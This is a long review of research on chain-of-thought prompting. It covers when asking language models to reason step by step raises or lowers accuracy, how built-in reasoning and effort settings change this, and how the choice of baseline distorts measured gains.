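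GPT-4o's loss from chain-of-thought prompting grew from roughly 5% to 15% between its shortest and longest chains of reasoning. The losses were smaller where the reasoning kept to the medical concepts in the note. On three difficult hospital tasks, a second model judging the reasoning found unsupported claims in 7.7% of GPT-4o's replies and in 23 to 28% of those from three open models. These findings are all correlational, and a long chain may partly be a sign of a question the model would have gotten wrong anyway.

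Contracts gave the opposite result. In *Can Small Models Reason About Legal Documents?*, Vaddi (2026) tested nine mostly small models on whether a contract clause implies a statement, contradicts it or does not mention it. Chain-of-thought raised average accuracy from 57.0% to 65.5%. Deciding whether one sentence follows from another is close to formal logic, where the gains are usually larger. Much of the clinical work is finding and copying out the right detail. In *LegalRewardBench* (2026), models that judged the quality of legal answers also usually did better with reasoning switched on. Ariel and colleagues measured only a small gain on HotpotQA, whose questions draw on several articles.

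### When the model has to remember

Models store many facts that they cannot produce on request. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) measured this gap on 13 models and 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They tested whether a model had stored a fact by giving it the text leading up to that fact and having it finish the sentence or answer a question about it. They then asked about the fact without that context, in two wordings and in both directions, such as where Oasis played their first gig and which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. A fact counted as known only if the model usually got all four versions right.

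GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95 to 98% of the facts, but without reasoning they failed to recall 25 to 33%. Across the models, reasoning recovered 40 to 65% of the facts that were stored but could not be recalled directly. GPT-4.1 and Google's Gemma 3 models reasoned in response to a chain-of-thought prompt, while the rest used their built-in reasoning.

It is odd that this works, since there is nothing to calculate. Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, looked for the reason by replacing the reasoning of Gemini 2.5 Flash with filler: the words "Let me think." over and over, to the same length. They used two sets of 1,000 factual questions. Accuracy in per cent:

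| What came before the answer | SimpleQA Verified | EntityQuestions |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (reasoning off) | 20.6 | 45.7 |
| Filler | 26.2 | 55.4 |
| The model's own reasoning | 27.9 | 56.9 |

The filler alone gave most of the gain, presumably because every extra token gives the model another pass through its layers. In 2022, Wei and colleagues found that a row of dots did not help LaMDA. Gekhman and colleagues suggest that models trained to reason have since learned to use the extra passes. On SimpleQA Verified, the benefit declined beyond about 2,000 tokens of filler.

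The content of the reasoning mattered more when they sampled up to 100 answers per question and checked whether any was correct. They extracted the facts from the model's reasoning, deleted any statement that gave away the answer, and gave the model the rest with reasoning off. This recovered most of the gain from reasoning. On the Nepal question, Gemini 2.5 Flash answered "Jitari Malla" without reasoning. It correctly named Birendra when given the facts about the other kings, but named the seventh king when given filler of the same length.

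The weakness of chain-of-thought is that the model may recall false facts while reasoning. On EntityQuestions, 71.1% of chains with only true facts ended in a correct answer, compared with 32.2% of chains with at least one false fact. On SimpleQA Verified, the figures were 41.4% and 26.4%. Part of this gap arises because hard questions produce both false facts and wrong answers, but Gekhman and colleagues still found a smaller gap when they compared chains for the same question.

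The gain on MMLU's knowledge questions is probably so small because the answer options already give models much of the help that reasoning would. Calderon and colleagues found that models struggled to answer questions in the reverse direction but not when they could pick the answer from a list. Results on medical questions without options fit this explanation. In *On the Robustness of Answer Formats in Medical Reasoning Models* (2025), Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite averaged 12.4% on four open-ended question sets when answering directly and 48.7% with chain-of-thought. That is only one model, and 12.4% is so low that something besides missing knowledge may have held the direct answers back.

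### When the model has to apply what it remembers

In early 2023 there was little evidence on professional questions. Hebenstreit, Praas and colleagues (2023) compared a direct prompt with nine reasoning prompts on six models in *An automatically discovered chain-of-thought prompt generalizes to novel models and datasets*. They took 33 questions from each of six multiple-choice sets: two on common sense, two on science and two from medical exams. Because the number of answer options differs between sets, they used a score that is 0 for guessing and 1 for getting every answer right.

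| Prompt | GPT-4 (95% interval) | Average of six models (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 0.71 (0.64–0.79) | 0.49 (0.45–0.52) |
| "Let's think step by step" | 0.80 (0.73–0.87) | 0.51 (0.47–0.55) |
| A longer phrase found by automated search | 0.83 (0.77–0.90) | 0.53 (0.50–0.57) |

The results give little support to Hebenstreit and colleagues' conclusion that the gains were robust. The intervals overlap in both columns, and the averages over six models differ by at most 0.04. Every prompt was tested on the same questions, so a paired comparison might have distinguished the prompts better. Even so, 198 questions are too few to detect a small gain, and 66 medical ones are far too few.

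Later studies used many more questions, and some found that chain-of-thought lowered accuracy. *When Chain-of-Thought Backfires* (Sadanandan and Behzadan, 2026) tested MedGemma-4B, a small medical model from Google, on 4,183 questions from MedMCQA, a set of Indian medical entrance exam questions. Accuracy fell from 47.6% to 41.9% with chain-of-thought, which turned 750 right answers into wrong ones and 512 wrong answers into right ones. In a case of organophosphate poisoning, the model identified the poison and named atropine as the antidote, but then kept reasoning and chose neostigmine, which was wrong.

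Their other conditions make the loss look less general:

| Comparison | Direct answer | Chain-of-thought | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard direct prompt, no examples | 47.6% | 41.9% | −5.7 |
| Minimal answer-only prompt, no examples | 43.0% | 41.9% | −1.1 |
| Both prompts with three worked examples | 35.7% | 40.8% | +5.1 |

On the same model and questions, the same technique loses nearly 6 points against one baseline and gains 5 against another. The experiment also capped replies at 256 tokens, which is fewer than 200 words, and marked unreadable answers as wrong, so a chain of thought cut off before its answer scored zero. Taking the option letter with the highest probability under the model scored 51.8%, higher than any method that used a written reply.

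That cap was probably too tight. Zhan, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *To Reason or Not to*, asked Qwen2.5-7B for reasoning of 100 to 600 words on four medical sets, and its accuracy peaked at around 200 to 300. They also let two small models choose whether to reason on each question, since recall questions might not need it. Compared with always reasoning, this changed accuracy by between −2.9 and +5.7 points and cut running time by 13 to 45%. The largest loss and the largest gain in accuracy both come from a set of 244 questions, where changes of that size are within sampling error. The experiment had no direct-answer condition, so it shows that a model can often skip the reasoning with little loss of accuracy, but not how much reasoning improves accuracy over answering directly.

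The biggest loss on a professional benchmark is in law, though the scoring may explain a good part of it. In Vaddi's experiment, CaseHOLD gives a model an excerpt from a court opinion and asks it to choose among five possible holdings (the legal rule that a cited case established). Average accuracy over the nine models fell from 53.7% with direct answers to 37.7% with chain-of-thought. When a reply contained several valid labels, the scoring program could take the first, so a model that rejected option A before choosing D would be scored as answering A. The 512-token limit may also have cut off some chains before they reached an answer.

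Giving a model specific reasoning steps doesn't reliably help either. In *Benchmarking Multi-Step Legal Reasoning*, Yu, Lin and colleagues (2025) built a test from 1,389 Chinese insider-trading decisions. Steps designed by legal experts gave mixed results, while asking each model to devise its own steps consistently helped. The standard prompt already asked for a complete chain of reasoning, so the study compares different ways of reasoning. Its scores measure the quality of the reasoning rather than final accuracy.

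### Predicting harm from psychology

People sometimes do worse when they think aloud. For example, witnesses who describe a face in words can become worse at recognising it. In *Mind Your Step (by Step)*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024; ICML 2025) used such findings to predict where chain-of-thought would fail. They expected it to fail on tasks where deliberation makes people worse and the cause also applies to models. They chose six tasks that meet the first condition and judged that three also meet the second.

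The results for GPT-4o:

| Task | Harm expected? | Direct answer | Chain-of-thought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge whether a string fits a hidden grammar | Yes | 87.5% | 64.4% |
| Pick out the same face from five photos | Yes | 64.0% | 51.2% |
| Learn labels for ten vehicles | Yes | 2.9 passes | 12.5 passes |
| Spot a contradiction (sentences from MNLI, a language-inference set) | No | 53.2% | 93.9% |
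| Judge the water level in a tilted cup | No | 38% | 40% |
| Choose the best of four apartments (closest choices) | No | 47% | 45% |

In the grammar task, the model sees strings of letters that follow an unstated set of rules and must decide whether new strings follow the same rules. People generalise such patterns better when they don't try to put them into words, since describing a pattern pushes them towards one definite rule. Recognising a face depends on the overall arrangement of its features, which is hard to describe in words. All six image-reading models did worse on faces with chain-of-thought, though one model's drop was well within chance. Two models scored below the 20% expected from guessing under either prompt.

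The vehicle task shows most clearly how reasoning can mislead. One feature matches the label 80% of the time, while each vehicle's unique colour identifies it exactly. The model gets feedback after each guess, so from the second pass on it has already seen every right answer. GPT-4o with direct answers usually had every label right by the second or third pass. With chain-of-thought it stayed at about eight out of ten, apparently because it kept relying on the 80% feature. Claude 3.5 Sonnet needed 2.3 passes to learn the labels with direct answers and 6.4 with chain-of-thought.

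The largest drop given in the paper's abstract, 36.3 points, is the difference between GPT-4o answering directly (94.0%) and OpenAI's o1-preview (57.7%) on a smaller set of grammar questions. Because o1-preview always reasons before answering, it had no direct-answer score to compare with. The two models also differ in many other ways, so the figure doesn't isolate the effect of a prompt. GPT-4o's own accuracy still fell sharply with chain-of-thought prompting, by 23.1 points on the full set and by 31.5 points on the smaller one (from 94.0% to 62.5%).

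Liu and colleagues compared their 50 results with 378 from Sprague and colleagues to test whether this method finds failures better than trying benchmarks at random. Their own results showed significantly more failures, and larger ones. They make no claim about how common such tasks are in ordinary use, and say that psychology experiments are not a representative sample of what people ask models to do. They also acknowledge that adapting the other three tasks for models may have removed whatever makes people fail at them. Some models still did worse on those tasks. Gemini 1.5 Pro fell from 73.2% to 68.2% on the contradiction task, and Llama 3.1 70B did far worse on the apartment task because it often gave no answer after deliberating.

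The grammar result complicates the rule that chain-of-thought helps with symbolic problems, since a short program could check any string against the grammar. That program would need the rules, though, and the model has only examples. Written steps help a model carry out a known procedure, but when it has to infer the procedure, putting a guess into words may commit it to a wrong one.

Liu and colleagues tested models from 2024, but later work has found similar effects in newer ones. In *BrainBench* (2026), a test of common sense, extended reasoning helped with questions about what a speaker intends. It hurt on trick questions about wording and on everyday physics, where models sometimes abandoned a correct first answer. In *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026), longer reasoning was associated with failure on questions about what other people believe. Limiting the number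 of reasoning tokens reduced the failures, which suggests that the extra reasoning caused some of them and that the association wasn't only a result of hard questions getting longer answers.

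## Does asking for reasoning still help models that reason unasked?

A model that already writes out its reasoning gains little from a prompt that asks for it. Most models released since 2024 reason this way unasked on mathematics, and many do so on other subjects too. Asking still helps models that tend to answer first and explain afterwards, but it takes more time and can make answers less consistent.

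### How models learned to reason without a request

Models in 2022 tended to give a final answer immediately. Developers changed this by adding many step-by-step solutions to the training data, as Cobbe and colleagues had done on a small scale in 2021. *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve* (Pushkin, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) shows the effect with a word problem. Someone has 10 liters of orange drink that is two-thirds water, spills one liter, and pours the rest into 15 liters of pineapple drink that is three-fifths water. How much water is in the mixture?

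Mathstral, a 7-billion-parameter model that the French company Mistral tuned for mathematics, received only the problem. It wrote six numbered steps, found 6 liters of water in one drink and 9 in the other, and answered 15. Llama 3.1 8B, a general-purpose model, opened with "16 liters", worked its way to 15, and then talked itself back to 16. Its reasoning came too late to affect the answer, much as in 2022, when Wei and colleagues put the reasoning after the answer and saw no gain. (The researchers picked this problem to show the contrast, and Llama sometimes does better.)

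From late 2024, reinforcement learning made models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1 much more likely to reason without being asked. The model writes many attempts at a problem, a program checks the final answers, and training makes the kind of text that led to correct answers more likely. Nobody has to write the solutions by hand. Long attempts in which the model checks its work and changes course succeed more often on hard problems, so models trained this way learn to write them.

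The style of the training data can make a large difference. In *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained the same 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on 80,000 mathematics solutions, once with long ones written by DeepSeek-R1 and once with ordinary short ones. On MATH-500, the first version scored 86.7% and averaged 4,341 tokens per reply, while the second scored 53.1% and averaged 430. Even the shorter replies were worked solutions of some 300 words, so neither version needed a prompt to tell it to show its working.

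### The failed replication of 2024

In *A Looming Replication Crisis in Evaluating Behavior in Language Models?*, Vaugrante, Niepert and Hagendorff (2024) were among the first to report that "Let's think step by step" no longer improved accuracy. In June 2024 they tested six models, from GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 8B to GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, on 750 questions that they had checked by hand, 150 from each of five benchmarks. Pooled over all models and questions, the change in accuracy from adding the phrase was 0%.

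The largest gain on any one benchmark was 2.8 points on NumGLUE, a set of arithmetic problems, and it was not statistically significant. Llama 3 70B's loss of 11.3 points on StrategyQA was significant at the 5% level, but six models and five benchmarks make 30 comparisons, and one or two would be expected to reach that level by chance alone.

The researchers called this evidence of a coming replication crisis. I think it is weaker evidence against the 2022 findings than that suggests, because the comparison had changed. Their baseline was the plain question with an instruction to put the final answer after a marker, and they deliberately left the models free to reason before it. GPT-4o wrote an average of 531 characters per reply without the phrase and 931 with it, and its accuracy was practically identical. Three of the five benchmarks also test common sense, everyday facts or school science,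 where Sprague and colleagues found little gain on any model.

Vaugrante and colleagues suspected that newer models reason by default. They noted that GPT-3.5 benefited more than GPT-4o, although neither gain was significant. Later studies, which separated models that reason from models that don't, support their suspicion.

### Twenty-five attempts at each question

*The Decreasing Value of Chain of Thought in Prompting* (Meincke, Mollick and colleagues, 2025), a Wharton School report, is the most careful test of the phrase on models from 2024 and early 2025. It tests eight models, three of them reasoning models, on the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond. Each model answered each question 25 times under each prompt, because a model can get the same question right on some attempts and wrong on others.

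Two of the three conditions did not ask for reasoning. The "direct" condition included an instruction to answer without any explanation or thinking. The "default" condition gave the model only the question, without even an instruction about answer format. The third condition added "Think step by step."

The table shows the change in points from the direct prompt to the step-by-step prompt. A question counts as always right only if all 25 answers were correct.

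| Model | Reasoning model? | Average accuracy | Questions always right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | No | +13.5 | Fell |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | No | +11.7 | +10.1 |
| GPT-4o | No | Between +4.4 and +11.7 | No significant change |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | No | Between +4.4 and +11.7 | −17.2 |
| GPT-4o mini | No | +4.4 (not significant) | Fell |
| o4-mini | Yes | +3.1 | No significant change |
| o3-mini | Yes | +2.9 | No significant change |
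| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Yes | −3.3 | −13.1 |

Average accuracy and the share of questions a model gets right on all 25 attempts can move in opposite directions. Suppose a model always gets an easy question right when it answers directly, but 98% of the time when it reasons first. Its average on that question barely changes, but its chance of 25 correct answers in a row falls to 0.98²⁵, or about 60%. At 95% per attempt, the chance is 28%. A hard question that goes from 2 correct answers out of 25 to 15 raises the average a lot but doesn't change the stricter measure. For Gemini 1.5 Pro, the 17.2-point drop on that measure means it answered 34 fewer questions correctly on every attempt. Meincke and colleagues conclude that reasoning helps with difficult questions but introduces occasional errors on easy ones. The average alone is therefore not enough for someone who needs the same correct answer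 every time.

In the default condition, where no instruction prevented it, many of the supposedly non-reasoning models wrote a short chain of thought. Part of the gain in the upper rows therefore comes from a baseline instruction that suppressed this reasoning, and the size of the gain depends on which baseline is used.

The step-by-step prompt gave the reasoning models small gains, but their replies took 10 to 20 seconds longer, an increase of 20 to 80%. The other models took 5 to 15 seconds longer than for a direct answer, an increase of 35 to 600%. The researchers judged that the gain for reasoning models rarely justified the wait. That seems right for most uses, though 15 seconds is a short wait if a wrong answer would have serious consequences.

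### Mathematics, with and without worked examples

GPQA mixes recall with calculation. On school mathematics, where chain-of-thought prompts used to bring their largest gains, Pushkin and colleagues tested three models from 2024 on GSM8K. They gave the model the problem alone, the problem with "Let's think step by step" at the start of its reply, or the problem after 1 to 16 worked examples. Accuracy in per cent:

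| Model | Problem only | "Let's think step by step" | Best with GSM8K's own solutions as examples | Best with the model's own solutions as examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathstral 7B | 83.8 | 86.1 | 74.2 | 85.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 88.6 | 90.9 | 87.6 | 91.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67.3 | 81.4 | 80.3 | 84.4 |

The phrase added 2.3 points for Mathstral and Qwen, which is about 30 questions out of 1,319. It added 14.1 points for Llama, the model that had answered "16 liters" right away. So asking for reasoning still helps a lot when a model doesn't reliably reason before answering.

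Worked examples from the dataset, the method Wei and colleagues introduced, lowered Mathstral's accuracy by almost 10 points. Pushkin and colleagues explain this as a trade-off between guidance and distraction. In their account, the examples show the model how to break up a problem, which it already knows, but also push it to copy someone else's style and format. Examples the model had written itself did little or no harm, which fits that explanation.

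The columns with examples are biased in the method's favor, because they show the best of several set-ups, chosen by their scores on the test questions. But the paper's text overstates how much examples hurt Qwen's accuracy. It gives 83.4% as the best score with GSM8K's solutions, a loss of 5 points, while the paper's results include 87.6%, a loss of 1 point.

The scoring method caused a much larger distortion. With one worked example, Qwen scored 3.0% when a program searched its replies for the dataset's answer marker, and 86.9% when the researchers asked it to restate the final number from the same solutions. The model had not copied the marker from the single example, so 96.5% of its replies counted as invalid. Adding examples steadily raised the 3.0% score to 81.1%, but nearly all of that gain came from formatting rather than better solutions.

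*Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (Cheng, Pan and colleagues, 2025) found the opposite fault in widely used testing software. For GSM8K, the software took the last number in a reply as the answer, so it misread many replies that gave the answer in a box, as instructed. This lowered the scores of prompts without examples. After the researchers fixed this, those prompts scored higher than prompts with the eight classic examples from 2022.

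They then tested several published ways of choosing examples for the prompt, using GSM8K, the 5,000 test problems of MATH, and models of up to 72 billion parameters. Every prompt included "Please reason step by step", so the comparison shows what examples add to that instruction. The strong models almost always did as well or better without examples. Where examples did better on GSM8K, the difference was around 0.2 percentage points, or roughly three questions.

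Llama 3.1 8B's results show how little a margin like that means. The model got 183 GSM8K questions wrong with no examples and 182 wrong with eight, but only 91 of these were the same questions. Adding the examples corrected 92 answers and made 91 others wrong. In a paired comparison, the true difference could be anywhere within about 2 percentage points of zero.

Cheng and colleagues also tried better examples, written by DeepSeek-R1 and by Qwen2.5-Max, a larger model. These usually led to higher accuracy than the classic examples, and in a few set-ups to higher accuracy than no examples. But the strong models seemed to make little use of them. When the researchers replaced half the text in the examples with "XXX", accuracy usually fell only a little, and the 72-billion-parameter model sometimes matched or slightly exceeded its original score.

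The older and weaker models (Llama 2 7B, the first Qwen 7B and Llama 3.2 1B) did improve significantly with examples. The gains reported in 2022 were therefore probably real for the models of that time, and they shrank as training taught models what the examples used to provide.

### Reasoning without an off switch

The models in these tests are now old, and the experiment is hard to set up on the strongest models of late 2026. According to Ariel and colleagues, the flagship models of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google reason by default and reject requests that turn reasoning off.

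Anthropic's models show how quickly built-in reasoning became standard. According to *Thinking*, a page of Anthropic's developer documentation, Claude Opus 4.8 used built-in reasoning only if a developer turned it on. Claude Opus 5 had it on by default but let developers turn it off in most settings. Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 return an error if a developer tries to turn it off. The smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 still lets developers turn it off, except at the two highest effort levels.

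OpenAI's models are split in a similar way. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists "low" as the lowest reasoning setting for the company's flagship, with no "none" option. OpenAI writes that GPT-6.1 Sol has the same minimum, while the faster GPT-6.1 Terra accepts "none".

Claude reasons by default, but it decides for each request whether reasoning would help, and may answer a simple factual question without any. On the flagship models, users can no longer prevent it from reasoning. Experimenters therefore can't use the plain question as a condition without reasoning, and a chain-of-thought prompt mostly asks the model to do what it would have done anyway.

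### Models that keep reasoning when told not to

A switch that turns reasoning off usually closes only the separate part of the reply where the model reasons before answering, so the model can still reason in the answer itself. Lei, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Inertia*, measured how often this happens on six models, including DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GPT-5.4 and three sizes of Qwen3. They tested the models with reasoning set to off (or "minimal" for Gemini 3 Flash), first without and then with an added instruction to give the final answer directly without any reasoning. GPT-5.5 judged whether the text around the answer contained at least one real step towards it, such as a calculation, and agreed with five human readers 98.8% of the time.

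The share of replies with such a step was:

| Kind of question | Reasoning off | Reasoning off, plus the strict instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Yes/no (BoolQ, StrategyQA) | 5.2% | 0.1% |
| Multiple choice (MMLU, MMLU-Pro) | 45.6% | 5.4% |
| Free-form mathematics (GSM8K, MATH) | 99.7% | 62.0% |

The switch alone did almost nothing on mathematics. The strict instruction worked on the first two kinds of question with little loss of accuracy. On mathematics, it raised the share of bare answers from near zero to about 40% in the five models whose reasoning could be switched off fully, and their average accuracy fell by about 15 points. If the whole loss came from those bare answers, skipping the steps lowered accuracy on those questions by nearly 40 points.

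Models might reason unasked because a question is mathematical or because it offers no options to choose from. Lei and colleagues gave Qwen3-32B, with its reasoning mode off, MMLU and MMLU-Pro questions with numerical answers, each in three formats. The model answered without reasoning 62.5% of the time when asked whether a proposed answer was correct, 10.5% of the time when given the original options, and never when given no options. Its accuracy was 78.9%, 77.8% and 52.6% respectively, although part of the last drop reflects the loss of lucky guesses.

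How often a model writes out steps can also depend on the subject. On multiple-choice MMLU questions, Qwen3-32B wrote an explicit step in about 4% of its replies in the humanities and 60% in science and mathematics, so it wrote steps mostly where Sprague and colleagues found that they help. DeepSeek-V4-Flash wrote steps in more than two-thirds of its replies in every subject area.

Models can fail to reason even when asked. With reasoning turned off, GPT-5.4 still mostly gave bare answers to yes/no and multiple-choice questions when told to think step by step, whereas the other models generally started reasoning again.

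Wang and colleagues saw the same leak a year earlier in Qwen3-8B, and their numbers show how much accuracy it carries. They compared it with Qwen2.5 7B, an older model without built-in reasoning:

| | Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen3-8B, reasoning off | Qwen3-8B, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500, accuracy | 59.9% | 82.9% | 92.8% |
| MATH-500, tokens per reply | 703 | 958 | 4,384 |
| AIME 2024, accuracy | 6.7% | 24.0% | 63.3% |
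| AIME 2024, tokens per reply | 1,729 | 4,062 | 11,395 |

With reasoning off, Qwen3-8B still wrote "wait", "hmm" and similar words 646 times on MATH-500, while the older model never did. An outside model read replies that three sizes of Qwen3 wrote with reasoning off, and found reasoning in 92 to 100% of them. However, the one prompt that the paper prints in full asks the model to reason step by step, so some of this reasoning may have been requested. Lei and colleagues' prompts for the same condition asked only for a final answer in a box, so their results are better evidence that the models reason unasked.

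Reasoning seems to leak into the no-reasoning mode because the model is trained on both kinds of reply. Wang and colleagues trained one model on a mixture of long and short solutions, each marked with its mode. In no-reasoning mode, it averaged 2,971 tokens on MATH-500, compared with 430 for a model trained only on short solutions. Training on the long solutions before the mixture reduced the leak, as did a larger share of short solutions. Their combined recipe cut the average from 1,085 tokens to 585 without loss of accuracy, but the replies were still much longer than bare answers.

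### Asking for reasoning and setting its length

"Think step by step" is a plain-language request that a model may follow, ignore or not need. Reasoning effort, by contrast, is a parameter that a developer sends along with the prompt. Claude models have up to five effort levels, from "low" to "max", that control how often and how long the model reasons. According to OpenAI, lower effort on its models gives faster replies that use fewer tokens, and higher effort lets the model think more completely.

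The effort parameter controls reasoning more strongly than prompt wording does. Anthropic's *Steering thinking* advises developers to lower the effort level first and to reword the prompt only if that isn't enough. In the company's tests, adding "Answer directly without deliberating" to a message did not stop Claude Fable 5.2 from reasoning at medium effort or above.

Reasoning settings and written requests to reason are more alike than they seem. Anthropic's system writes the effort level into the text that the model receives, and Qwen3's switch is also a marker in the prompt. These markers probably work better than an ordinary request because training has associated them with a particular way of replying, though Lei and colleagues' results show that this association can be weak.

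Anthropic charges for reasoning tokens at the output rate, whether or not the user can see them. In a sample response in its documentation, 312 of the 348 billed tokens are reasoning. A user who asks for a one-word answer may therefore be billed for a page of text. A limit on the total length of the reply also counts the hidden reasoning, so a limit that was generous for a direct answer can cut a reasoning model off before it answers.

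Chain-of-thought prompts can now also lead to refusals. Anthropic warns that several recent Claude models, including Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5, may refuse a prompt that tries to get their internal reasoning into the reply. Asking a model to show its working for a sum is presumably safe, but a prompt written in 2023 to extract as much reasoning as possible may now get no answer.

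## How does the choice of direct answer change the measured gain?

If a model writes out reasoning when the prompt asked for the answer alone, its "direct" answer already has some of the benefit of a chain-of-thought prompt, and the measured gain is smaller. Some models do this on nearly every question and others almost never, so the effect differs between models. A ranking of models by gain can therefore depend on how a researcher obtained the direct answers. In November 2026, Ariel and colleagues published the fullest test of this, measuring every gain against both a baseline where the model was asked to answer directly and one where it was forced to.

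### One question under three conditions

In one MATH-500 question, Remmy wants to divide 10 by two thirds and needs to know what number to multiply 10 by. The answer is 3/2. A 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model replied in three ways:

| Condition | What the model received | Reply | Length | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requested baseline | The question and "Give only the final answer, without any working" | An explanation of reciprocals, then 3/2 | 84 tokens | Correct |
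| Forced baseline | The same, with the opening of the answer box already written into the reply | 10 × 3/2 | 12 tokens | Wrong |
| Chain-of-thought | The question and "Let's think step by step" | Full working, then 3/2 | 218 tokens | Correct |

In the forced baseline, the researchers stopped the model after at most 16 tokens. On this question, the requested answer was already right and the forced answer was wrong, so chain-of-thought improved only on the forced one.

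The main panel had 29 downloadable models (28 on BIG-Bench Hard) from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral, Phi and Qwen families, with any built-in reasoning switched off. The researchers tested each model on GSM8K, MATH-500 and BIG-Bench Hard in all three conditions. They added HotpotQA after finishing the other analyses, to test whether their findings held on a benchmark not used in them. Because small changes in wording can shift accuracy, they averaged each condition's results over 24 templates that differed in phrasing and layout. They kept another 24 templates for a later test.

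The same experiment then covered six larger models, with up to 675 billion parameters. It also covered Qwen4-Max, the flagship model that Alibaba sells access to, on fewer questions. Alibaba's interface still lets users turn off the model's reasoning and write the start of its reply.

### What earlier studies subtracted

Ariel and colleagues also collected published claims that a prompting method helps some models more than others. In 20 of these studies the baseline was a direct answer of some kind. About half of the 20 tested chain-of-thought, and the rest tested methods such as worked examples or assigned roles. The studies obtained their direct answers in these ways:

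| Source of the direct answer | Studies | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| A request for the final answer only | 6 | Liu and colleagues; Meincke and colleagues |
| The question or task, with a free reply | 6 | Hebenstreit and colleagues |
| Worked examples that showed only answers | 4 | Wei and colleagues |
| A cue such as "The answer is", or the probability of each option | 4 | Kojima and colleagues |

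Only the four studies in the last row constrained the reply. In the other 16, nothing stopped the model from reasoning first.

That does not mean the models reasoned in all 16. The GPT-3 models of 2022 usually gave only an answer when the examples contained only answers. Some researchers have also checked for the problem, including Sprague and colleagues, who measured where in each reply the answer appeared. The count shows how rarely a study's design ruled the problem out, which matters more for recent models.

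### How often models reason anyway

To measure the habit, Ariel and colleagues calculated the share of a model's requested answers that ran past 16 tokens, the limit in the forced baseline. They call this share *w*, and calculating it requires only the lengths of the replies, not an answer key. The panel's average *w* was 43% on both mathematics benchmarks and 32% on BIG-Bench Hard. On GSM8K, *w* ranged from 0% for some models to 100% for others.

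A long reply may not contain reasoning, so the researchers had Claude Opus 5 check 2,525 requested answers for at least one step that the question did not already state. Its judgments matched those of two human raters about as often as the raters' judgments matched each other. At most 1% of the short answers contained such a step, compared with 63% of the long answers on GSM8K, 68% on MATH-500 and 44% on BIG-Bench Hard. Most of the other long answers only added text, such as a restatement of the question. The panel therefore reasoned in roughly 27%, 29% and 14% of its requested answers on the three benchmarks, and *w* is an upper limit on that share.

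Model size does not seem to determine *w*. On GSM8K it was 27% for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 and 41% for the 70-billion-parameter version, but below 1% for the 675-billion-parameter Mistral Large 3. Details of training probably matter more. In one experiment by Wang and colleagues, the average no-reasoning reply on MATH-500 fell from 2,214 tokens to 870 when the long solutions came first in training.

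Models also reasoned more on harder questions. Ariel and colleagues rated a question's difficulty by how many of the other models' forced answers were wrong. On both mathematics benchmarks, each extra 10 points of difficulty multiplied the odds of a long answer by 1.11, so an extra 50 points raised the odds by about 70%.

The wording of the request had a large effect on how often the models showed their working. With no instruction about working, they answered almost every GSM8K question at length. When the prompt told them not to show any working "under any circumstances", they still did so a third of the time. Forced accuracy stayed between 22.8% and 25.1% under all six wordings, whereas requested accuracy rose and fell with *w*.

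### The corrected gain

If one knows *w*, one can predict how much smaller the gain over a requested baseline will be. Let *C* be a model's accuracy with chain-of-thought and *F* its forced accuracy. Suppose that long requested answers are as accurate as chain-of-thought replies, and that short ones are as accurate as forced answers. The model's requested accuracy is then

*R* = *wC* + (1 − *w*)*F*

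and its gain over the requested baseline is

*C* − *R* = (1 − *w*)(*C* − *F*)

Ariel and colleagues call the right-hand side the corrected gain. It is half the forced gain for a model that answers half of the questions at length, and zero for a model that answers all of them at length.

Qwen4-Max gave long answers to 79% of requests on the 398 MATH-500 questions that have numeric answers. Its gain over the forced baseline was 16.0 points, so the formula predicts a gain over the requested baseline of

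(1 − 0.79) × 16.0 ≈ 3.4 points

The measured gain was 2.7 points, and 3.4 is within the margin of error. The two baselines differ by 13.3 points for this model, almost entirely because of its long answers.

The formula did about as well on two of the other three benchmarks. These results come from a smaller run with 100 questions per benchmark (differences may be off by 0.1 because of rounding):

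| Qwen4-Max | Chain-of-thought accuracy | Requested accuracy | Forced accuracy | *w* | Gain over forced baseline | Corrected gain | Measured gain over requested baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 96.3% | 94.9% | 90.2% | 76% | 6.1 | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| MATH-500 | 98.9% | 95.5% | 83.9% | 76% | 15.0 | 3.6 | 3.3 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 92.0% | 84.0% | 75.9% | 39% | 16.2 | 9.9 | 8.0 |
| HotpotQA | 66.0% | 63.5% | 63.9% | 1% | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.4 |

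The two assumptions behind the formula hold only roughly. Across the panel, long requested answers on MATH-500 were correct 38.0% of the time, while forced answers to the same questions were correct 17.7% of the time and chain-of-thought replies 46.9%. Long answers therefore gave about 70% of the benefit of chain-of-thought, and less for many individual models. Short requested answers were correct 24.3% of the time, close to the 27.9% for forced answers. For Qwen4-Max, the formula instead predicts too large a gain on MATH-500 and BIG-Bench Hard, perhaps because the model tends to reason on the questions where it needs to.

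### Which of two models gains more

Two of the larger models show what this does to a comparison. These are their results on GSM8K, scored by content:

| | Llama 3.1 70B | Mistral Large 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Chain-of-thought accuracy | 95.1% | 96.8% |
| Requested accuracy | 56.4% | 56.5% |
| Forced accuracy | 34.5% | 56.2% |
| *w* | 41% | 0.3% |
| Gain over requested baseline | 38.8 | 40.4 |
| Gain over forced baseline | 60.6 | 40.6 |

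The two models gain about the same from chain-of-thought over the requested baseline, with Mistral slightly ahead, but Llama gains 20 points more over the forced baseline. Llama scored well on the requested baseline largely because it worked out two in five of its answers in writing instead of answering directly.

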